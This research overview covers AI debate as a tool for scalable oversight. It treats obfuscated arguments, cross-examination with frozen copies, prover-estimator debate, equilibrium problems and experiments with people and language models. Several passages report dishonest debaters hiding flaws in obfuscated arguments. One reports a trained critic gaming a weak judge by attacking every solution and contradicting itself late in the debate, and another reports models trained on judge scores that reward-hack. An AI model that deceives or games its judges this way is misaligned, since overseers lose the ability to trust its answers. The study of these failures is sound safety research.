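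The write-up also gives an example from physics. Beth Barnes, playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, knew that without friction the pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

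A reader commenting on the December report suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step, but warned that an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems. Such experience is hard to turn into steps a judge can check.

### Why limited debaters lead to MA

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, "we can only trust conclusions in MA". MA stands for Merlin–Arthur, after a powerful wizard who offers proofs and a king who checks them with coin flips. A problem is in MA if a polynomial-time verifier with coin flips can do the following:

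- If the true answer is yes, some proof of polynomial length makes the verifier accept with probability above 2/3.
- If the true answer is no, the verifier accepts every such proof with probability below 1/3.

MA contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. It therefore falls short of both the NEXP result and the original result about debate.

If Bob can't be relied on to find an error, the judge can trust an argument only when it is short enough for someone to check every step. The debaters could then write their arguments out in full and have a model that imitates a human check them. This amounts to Merlin's proof and Arthur's check, so the debate adds little. One commenter proposed nearly this, with debaters who exchange complete written arguments before quoting from them. The reply was that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

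Barnes and Christiano allowed one exception, for long arguments that fail only if many of their steps are wrong, because if such an argument fails, a random check would probably find an error. Their statement about MA is an informal conclusion about the debate rules they knew, not a proof that no better protocol exists. They also thought the limit mattered in practice. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but they are much less often able to write out an argument in which a layperson could check every step.

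### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by using the written form of cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step and Bob names a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that if a protocol assumes an honest debater with unlimited computing power, the only way to win may be to search every possible solution, which no language model can do. They therefore limit the honest debater to polynomial time.

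The judge checks the step that Bob names, asking a human at most one question. If the computation takes T steps, Bob finds the error in roughly T log T time, because he can run the computation himself and compare Alice's record with his own. For T = 1,000,000, that is about 20 million operations, up to a constant factor. He doesn't need to know Alice's plans, because all her commitments are written down.

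The guarantee requires that the honest debater can predict the human's answers and that the full record is short enough to write out. For computations with random human answers, small errors in the predicted probabilities must also have only a limited effect on the result. The method also covers problems in NP and MA, even when the checking involves human judgement, provided that an honest Alice already has the proof.

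Brown-Cohen and colleagues state these theorems for debate "with cross-examination", but the copies have little role in them. When the human's answers are fixed, nobody questions a copy, and the only part of their definition that matters is that the judge may read selected places in the transcript. When the human's answers are random, each debater gets random numbers from a copy of the other, but their computer-checked proof of that theorem uses an outside source of randomness instead. The step to NEXP depended on a table too large to write down, and doubly-efficient debate does not use such a table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy for computations whose human-readable record is too long to write.

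*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that the problem returns if Alice writes less. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. Writing everything out takes a million steps. Alice would do much less work if she wrote her own 1,000 steps and explained only the one that Bob challenges. But she may write a record in which neither debater can answer any of the questions and exactly one of her answers is wrong. Bob then has to expand all 1,000 steps to find it, which again takes a million steps.

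The post suggests that Bob should be able to challenge Alice to solve related problems that he has constructed so that he knows the answers. In the RSA example, he could multiply two large primes he has chosen and ask her whether the product has a factor below some number. If she does no better than chance, the judge has no reason to trust her claims about the factors of RSA-2048. The post presents this as a research direction and says the idea works in some examples and fails in others.

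### Asking Bob for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw at all. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes Alice find the errors in his probabilities instead:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the claim into q subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
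3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. The system draws a combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

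Suppose Alice says that a composite number has no factor in any of ten intervals, when exactly one interval contains a factor and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks is very probably true, in which case Bob's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that interval into ten again, his figures for the parts are off by about one point. Alice gains almost nothing, even though Bob hasn't found the factor.

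The protocol's soundness, its guarantee for Bob, holds even if Alice uses an obfuscated argument. Whatever her strategy, there is a Bob only moderately larger than she is who keeps her average reward close to what she deserves for her share of correct answers. This Bob is a circuit that can run Alice's strategy at every gate, so the protocol keeps a practical form of the 2020 assumption about mutual knowledge. The circuit's size grows in proportion to q·2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims. For three subclaims, 2<sup>3q</sup> is 512, but for ten it is about a billion, so q has to stay small. The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute, so training would have to find him some other way.

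An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can also answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so is 4-stable, because overturning it would require reversing a quarter of the favourable studies. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is only 10-stable. If exactly one subclaim is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, then each is wrong with probability one tenth, but the conclusion always changes.

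Stability determines how many debates training needs to get a useful signal. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, an argument has a million final claims, and a Bob who picks at random might need a million debates to hit a single flaw. If the argument is 4-stable, 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 debates are enough, up to a constant factor. If it is only 10-stable, the number does not fall. The reduction is therefore largest when there are many subclaims and none of them matters much, but the bound on Bob's size is also worst in that case.

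An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, and the July 2026 version instead uses the probability of error in each subclaim separately. Its guarantees hold on average over many questions, and only if Bob adapts to a strategy that Alice has already fixed. An honest Alice may lose with a true claim if her only argument for it is unstable. The paper treats this as erring on the side of safety, and suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a proof checker such as Lean and use the protocol for the rest.

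The protocol still uses part of the frozen-copy idea. In the last round, the system runs Alice without showing her the rest of the debate and asks her for the few bits of the proof that the human needs, so nobody has to write out the whole proof. But the theorem covers only proofs of polynomial length, for problems where both yes-answers and no-answers have such proofs. An argument about 2<sup>300</sup> entries would need about 300 rounds even with two subclaims in each, and the guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of ρ every round. With ρ equal to 2, the reward would be about one part in 2<sup>301</sup>, far too small for any training process to detect.

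## Does the game have an equilibrium?

Some cross-examination games have no equilibrium when a debater's copies share no secret and each makes its own random choices. The complexity results assume that both debaters play as well as possible, but without an equilibrium there may be no pair of strategies that are each best against the other. An equilibrium does exist when the truth guarantees one side a win.

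A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, neither player would lose anything by announcing their probabilities in advance.

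Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with frozen copies has no equilibrium. Cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues called this "obviously weird" and feared it would make training unstable.

### Rock-paper-scissors in teams

They didn't give a proof, but they illustrated the problem with a small game. Two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors, and all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses. Neither team can coordinate in a way the other doesn't know about.

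Suppose team A's players each choose uniformly at random, so they pick different moves two times in three. Team B's players can both play rock every time. Team B then wins when A's players differ or both choose scissors, which happens in seven games out of nine. It draws when they both choose rock and loses when they both choose paper, each of which happens in one game out of nine.

Team A could avoid mismatches by always playing rock, but then B always plays paper. Nothing in between works either. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and let M be the probability that A's players match. B has three simple replies: both play rock, both play paper or both play scissors. Any move on which A's players match beats one of these replies, loses to another and draws with the third. B's average result over the three replies is therefore

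1 − M.

If M is less than 1, at least one of the replies wins on balance. If M equals 1, A's players always make one particular move, and B can beat it. The same argument works for A against B. In an equilibrium, both teams would therefore have to win on balance, which is impossible.

This argument lets a team change both players' strategies at once. If only one player may change at a time, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, and in this game all four players choosing uniformly at random is one. A player who switches to always playing rock gains nothing, because their teammate still matches them only a third of the time. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* that team games always have this weaker kind of equilibrium, although it can matter which team commits first. The stronger definition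 is more natural for debate because all of Alice's copies run on the same weights and she can change them together.

### What a secret die restores

Now suppose each team has a die that only its members can see. The members roll it to choose a move, and both play that move. They never mismatch, and the opponents can't predict them, so no reply wins on average. If both teams do this, they are in equilibrium.

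Partly shared randomness helps too. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Dicey Games*, consider three teammates who win if they and an opponent all say "heads" or all say "tails". The teammates can guarantee a 1/8 chance of winning with separate dice, and a 1/2 chance with one die that all three can see. If each pair shares a die but no die is shared by all three, they can guarantee about 0.278. Teammates don't need to talk before each game to share randomness. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, points out that they could use a common clock to seed a random-number generator. In a debate between copies of one model, this would work only if the opponent couldn't read the clock.

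The secret that restores the equilibrium also helps a dishonest debater hide a flaw. In the triangle game with two colours, Bob names a side, and the judge asks two copies for the colours at its ends, which Alice claims are different. If the copies randomise separately and Bob knows their probabilities, he can name a side where the same colour has a probability of at least half at both ends. The triangle always has such a side, and the two copies give matching colours there at least half the time, so Alice passes at most half the time.

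If Bob has to reveal his probabilities first, his best strategy is to choose each side with probability 1/3. Alice then uses a table that breaks only one side, and she passes with probability 2/3. She can get the same probability without knowing anything about Bob if she uses a secret seed to choose at random which side to break.

The difference is much larger for the chain of 1,024 variables. These are Alice's chances of passing one check if Bob can't question her copies before he names a constraint:

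| | Triangle | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| No shared secret, and Bob knows Alice's probabilities | 50% | 50% |
| No shared secret, and Alice knows Bob's probabilities | 67% | 99.9% |
| Alice's copies share a secret seed | 67% | 99.9% |

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when it makes no difference who commits first. The first two rows differ, so neither game has an equilibrium without the secret. With the secret, Alice's chance is the same in either order, so an equilibrium exists.

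### One plan or many separate choices

The general cause is that Alice and her copies, counted as one player, have imperfect recall. Such a player can use a mixed strategy, picking a complete plan at random before play starts and following it throughout, or a behavioural strategy, making a separate random choice at each decision.

Kuhn's theorem shows that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent for a player who forgets nothing, because such a player can remember the first random choice and adjust the later ones to fit it. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, explain that this equivalence fails for forgetful players and, in the same way, for teams. A mixed strategy corresponds to teammates who agree on a plan, while a behavioural strategy corresponds to teammates who randomise independently. *Solution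 Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) points out that Nash's original proof that finite games have equilibria covers only mixed strategies.

Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the difference with a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices agree. With behavioural strategies, she can guarantee herself a payoff of at most 0, but the goalkeeper can't hold her below 1, so there is no equilibrium. With mixed strategies there is one, in which she chooses left both times or right both times with equal probability. Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies because they would give her a form of memory. In debate, a secret seed that every copy can read is this kind of memory.

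### A debate with an equilibrium only if the claim is true

Deciding whether a forgetful game has an equilibrium can itself be hard. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, prove this with a game that closely resembles a debate. Alice claims that a formula with m clauses can be satisfied:

1. Bob names a clause twice, without remembering his first choice the second time. If the two choices differ, he pays a penalty of m<sup>3</sup> and the game ends.
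2. Otherwise, Alice gives a value for each of the clause's three variables. Like a frozen copy, she sees only the variable in question and not the clause.
3. Bob receives 1 from Alice if the clause is false and nothing if it is true.

If the formula can be satisfied, there is a simple equilibrium. Alice answers from a satisfying assignment, and Bob always names the same clause.

Suppose the formula can't be satisfied, and m is 100. The penalty is a million. Bob can always avoid a loss by sticking to one clause, so in an equilibrium his average result must be at least 0. This requires him to name one clause more than 99% of the time. Alice can satisfy that clause, which keeps his average below 0.01. But as with copies that sample their answers independently, some clause must fail with probability at least 1/8. If Bob named that clause every time, he would average at least 0.125. The game has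 no equilibrium because he would always gain by switching.

An equilibrium exists exactly when Alice's claim is true, so deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the general problem is harder still, because distinguishing games with an equilibrium from games that lack even an approximate one is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete. Both results are stated in terms of the size of the written-out game tree, which is already exponential for a debate.

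### What the NEXP proof needs

The Succinct 3SAT proof does not depend on equilibria existing in general, because the side whose claim is true has a strategy that wins against every opponent. That strategy forms an equilibrium with any strategy the other side plays, since the winner can't do better than always winning and the loser can't prevent it.

The missing equilibrium affects soundness when Bob has to choose without knowing Alice's table or her copies' probabilities. For every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who beats her, but in games such as the chain, no single Bob beats them all. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor's published equality with NEXP avoids the problem because players in their games may pick a complete strategy at random before play begins.

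Barnes and colleagues give a more general condition for honest play. Suppose both debaters can choose which answer to defend, and the judge prefers honesty to each dishonest strategy more than half the time. Two honest debaters are then in equilibrium, because either would do worse by lying. No equilibrium can include a dishonest debater, because that debater would do better by being honest. Rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, has no move that beats both of the others. But the condition is an assumption about how well the judge decides, and cross-examination doesn't guarantee that it holds.

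### What training might do

Even if honest play is optimal, training may not reach it, because each debater learns while the other is changing. The team game shows one way this can happen. Suppose all four players choose uniformly, and a round is a draw if both teams mismatch. If team B changes its shared probabilities to 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, its players match 34% of the time, up from 33.3%, and its average result rises from 0 to about 0.007. Always choosing rock would raise it to 0.67. The slope is zero at the uniform point, so a training method that follows the slope could stay there. But any small change in B's probabilities improves its average result, and moving further in the same direction improves it more. Once B favours rock strongly enough, A gains by moving to paper, which gives B a reason to move again.

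In *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2021) proved that several standard training methods fail to reach equilibrium in a similar game. Two teams of two play a version of matching pennies in which a team incurs a penalty if its members disagree and the other team's agree. The only equilibrium in which no single player can gain by changing strategy has everyone choosing heads half the time. Gradient descent-ascent, in which each side repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves its own result, has probability zero of settling there from a random start. The same is true of three more elaborate methods when their steps are small enough. Kalogiannis and colleagues also designed a method that uses feedback to damp the movement, and it settles at the equilibrium if it starts close enough.

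Finding even this weaker equilibrium is hard in general. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that approximating one is PPAD-complete when each team has two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method for solving all of them. Anagnostides and colleagues see their result as an explanation for the failures that Kalogiannis and colleagues found. With one player on each side, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

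These results concern general methods and worst cases, so they don't show that training language models to debate must fail. Since the soundness proof only requires Bob to respond well to the current Alice, a developer might pause Alice's training while Bob learns to find her errors. But this works only if Bob can learn enough before her next update makes what he has learned obsolete.

Training can also stop too early. Tewolde and colleagues study a weaker equilibrium, in which changing any single decision while the others stay fixed brings no gain. Such an equilibrium always exists, but it can be far from the best outcome. For example, suppose the first of 1,024 variables must be 1 and each of the others must equal the one before it. Alice truthfully claims that all these constraints can be satisfied, but her copies currently answer 0 for every variable. If Bob tests constraints at random,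 changing only the first answer doesn't help her, because she then violates the constraint between the first two variables instead. She has to change all 1,024 answers to win every time. In a neural network, one update usually changes many answers together, which could help her escape this equilibrium or disrupt answers that were already right.

Finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for a single forgetful player, so Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, looked for the weaker kind of equilibrium in 61 test problems. Regret matching, a family of methods that favour actions that would have done better in the past, consistently found one faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude, and the results were at least as good. However, none of the problems had an opponent who was learning at the same time.

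Barnes and colleagues also raised a concern about the reward. They told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, so a debater who clearly lied even once should lose. This assumption will often be false early in training, when both debaters may be lying. A debater who cuts its lies from ten to one may then lose just as often and have little incentive to become more honest.

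## What have trials with people and language models shown?

Nobody seems to have published a test of the full frozen-copy rule. Barnes and colleagues tried it only informally, with people. Experiments with language models have since tested parts of the idea separately, and the closest one showed a modest gain.

### Physics debates with people

Barnes and colleagues first planned a conventional experiment. Debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, were to judge many transcripts. The team wanted to compare the judges' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They moved away from this plan, partly because such workers try to finish as fast as possible. But debates also failed to work reliably with very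 smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

The team then set a target of more than 90% correct judgements within ten minutes. They could tell without large samples whether a set of rules came close, so they could change the rules quickly. They mostly tested the rules among themselves, because each version still had failures that were easy to find.

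The team needed questions from *Thinking Physics* that debaters reliably got right and attentive judges often got wrong. The debaters also had to understand why the answer was right. The team had trouble with a question about Slinky toys because videos showed what happens, but none of the members could easily find a convincing explanation.

One free-text debate, about floating ice, shows how the dishonest debater avoided committing to an answer. The honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "the density varying" meant and replied with a new question.

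Cross-examination was one of several changes meant to stop this. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but they did not publish how often judges were right with or without it, or how many debates used it. The same rules also required debaters to split their arguments into short claims and settle one narrow dispute, so any improvement could have come from those changes instead.

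In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. Cross-examination does not expose such arguments.

### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state, so Barnes and colleagues wrote two sets of rules meant to give human debaters the same incentives that cross-examining frozen copies would give AI debaters.

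The first is backtracking. When an answer surprises the examiner, the debaters return to the round it concerns and replay the debate from there. They have to share enough of their thinking to rarely surprise each other, and to play in good faith. The method can therefore show how a debate goes when both sides keep their meanings fixed, but not whether the rule would restrain someone determined to cheat.

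The second uses teams of two and had not been tested when it was published. If Bob challenges one of Alice's answers, her partner, who sees only the earlier transcript, answers the same question. Bob's team wins if his partner can tell which answer is Alice's. To help the partners, the debaters may write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean.

Readers of the write-up quickly found ways to abuse this:

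- **Blind guessing.** Bob's partner has an even chance of guessing right without any evidence. A dishonest team that expects to win one debate in ten can raise its chances to one in two by making a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess means losing.
- **Leaking information.** The partner of whoever makes the challenge gets to read the whole debate. A debater caught between two stories could therefore make a challenge just to let the partner know which story to tell.
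- **Using up the challenge.** If the rules allow only one challenge per debate to limit such leaks, a dishonest team can make it early so that the honest team can't.

One reader proposed a version without blind guessing. Bob asks a yes-or-no question, and he wins outright if Alice and her partner answer differently. Alice and her partner can avoid disagreeing by always answering "yes", but Bob can sometimes counter this by wording the question so that "yes" supports his case.

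A frozen copy avoids the guessing because the judge sees its answer directly. It also avoids the leaks because the system can discard the copy before it passes anything on.

### One language model questions another

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) used cross-examination to find factual errors. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, asks the examinee questions about it. The examiner may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before it accepts or rejects the claim. The same model can play both roles with different instructions.

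In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

These are the results for trivia questions when GPT-3 examined its own claims, about a quarter of which were false:

| Method | False claims rejected | Rejected claims that were really false |
|---|---|---|
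| Ask "Are you sure?" | 19.8% | 80.3% |
| Invite the model to say "I don't know" | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| One cross-examination | 64.6% | 81.6% |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 72.1% | 83.1% |

An examination took six or seven questions on average. The majority vote tripled the number of questions, and the extra examinations caught another 7.5% of the false claims.

Each prompt to the examinee included the outputs of earlier rounds, so the examinee was not a frozen copy. It could have adjusted its later answers to fit the earlier ones, although nothing rewarded it for doing so.

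Cohen and colleagues studied 96 examinations by hand and found that most failures involved false answers from the examinee. In one, the model had claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Asked how many corners it has, the model repeated "eight" and added that three edges meet at each, which describes a cube. A copy with no memory could repeat the same mistake just as consistently. Cross-examination can reveal conflicting answers, but when false answers agree, someone still has to know that they are wrong.

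### Questions in separate contexts

Recent experiments have questioned models that have no memory of other questions. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), each question about a fictional case is a separate request that includes none of the model's earlier answers. When the model makes its final decision, it can't see what it said about the reliability of a source. The drawback is that every request has to repeat all the information about the case. The experiment was designed to study how models use evidence, so it doesn't measure whether separating the questions makes answers more accurate.

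In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested consistency by measuring how much models' answers changed when on-topic but neutral text was added to a task. Across 26 models and six benchmarks, answers that changed less were more likely to be correct. Each check requires at least one extra answer, and it flags suspect answers without correcting them.

Correcting them is harder. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a method called Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its own claims, answers those questions independently and then revises the draft. Four models tried this on three kinds of problem:

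| Problem | Errors without the checks | Errors with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formulas | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Crystal symmetry groups | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energies | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The method has four stages instead of one, but it hardly reduced the errors. If a model hasn't learned the right formula, asking again in isolation doesn't supply it.

Separate questioning may work better when the model's first statement is deliberately false. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), models wrote two true and two false statements about a film or book. They later judged the same statements without seeing their original labels, and their judgements matched the labels to a considerable extent. But these models had no reason to defend the false statements. A copy of a dishonest Alice, frozen just after she makes a false claim, retains the information about which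 side she is on and may defend that side.

### Two provers who cannot communicate

The closest thing to a test of the frozen-copy rule is in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024). They trained GPT-4o-mini to question two stronger GPT-4o models, which acted as separated provers, and then decide whether a program met its specification. They made the faulty programs by having a model insert a subtle bug into a correct solution, typically by changing about seven characters.

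After eight rounds of training, the verifier with two separated provers was about 11% more accurate than one trained without provers. A verifier with only one prover improved by about the same amount, so separating two provers brought no clear gain in average accuracy. The second prover did help with the hardest programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test ten times, the verifier with two separated provers had the fewest programs that it got wrong every time.

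Hammond and Adam-Day also tried a simpler task, deciding whether two small networks of points and lines have the same structure. With one prover, the verifier learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly, but with two it did not improve. They explain that a simple method works for this task and that learning is harder for the verifier with more than one prover. A model may therefore not learn to use the extra power that separated provers provide in theory.

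Unlike in frozen-copy debate, each prover in the experiment remembers its own conversation with the verifier, so it can adapt its later answers to earlier questions. Both provers also have the same goal, so there is no Bob who knows where the flaw is and chooses the questions. Training took a lot of compute because each of the eight rounds fine-tuned the models again from scratch on all the earlier conversations.

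Even a successful test of this kind would depend on trusting whoever runs the models. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) points out that a verifier cannot check that a prover has no memory or that two provers are independent. A developer who controls the software can enforce both conditions, but an outside judge has to trust that the developer has done so.

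### Current debate training

Researchers now train language models through debate, but the published experiments don't use frozen copies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses cross-examination as an addition to debate. The company's later experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, uses a simpler structure in which one model gives a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies. When the researchers instead trained a single model directly on the judge's scores, its accuracy rose at first and then fell while its scores kept rising. Debate training reduced this problem.

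Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a much smaller model as the judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, and they improved more than when it argued without a critic. However, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

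In the longest version of the debate, the critic often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Cross-examination is supposed to bring out such contradictions. Here the critic contradicted itself without being questioned, and the weak judge still tended to side with it. A frozen copy's answer would help only if the proposer had a chance to show it and the judge took contradictions seriously.

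Other recent work also suggests that the results of debate depend heavily on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helps more than a single adviser only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate led human judges, but not weaker AI judges, to correct their judgments. A trial of frozen copies with a weak AI judge could therefore fail even if the rule would help a human judge.

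It is also unclear how much the opponent has to learn. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating several responses and keeping the best. Improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides. If this also holds for frozen copies, a first trial could keep the examiner fixed and avoid some of the instability of training both debaters at once.

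The most detailed plan for using debate in practice, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), uses prover-estimator debate instead of cross-examination. It sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that an AI research assistant trained through debate was safe to use inside the company. The UK AI Security Institute's version of the sketch mentions cross-examination only in connection with the NEXP result, which it sets aside because the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. One of the sketch's main requirements is that training comes close to an equilibrium, which some games with frozen copies do not have. However, Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran the first full trial of prover-estimator debate with language models and found that the incentives went wrong even though they had matched the rewards to the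 theory.

In May 2026, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, by a former school debater, proposed adding cross-examination to AI debate. It drew on American policy debate, in which speakers question their live opponents for three minutes after each opening speech. The debater later found the 2020 posts and suggested returning to that work with today's models. Debate researchers who replied doubted that human debating formats had much to offer beyond examples of how debates go wrong, and warned that extra roles and rules could make training harder to analyse.

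Computing cost is probably not the main obstacle to a first trial. Wells and colleagues spent about $250 on roughly 51,000 debates, or about half a cent each. At those prices, ten frozen copies that each read 1,000 tokens and answered in 50 would add about 0.14 cents per debate, not counting any training on the copies' answers.
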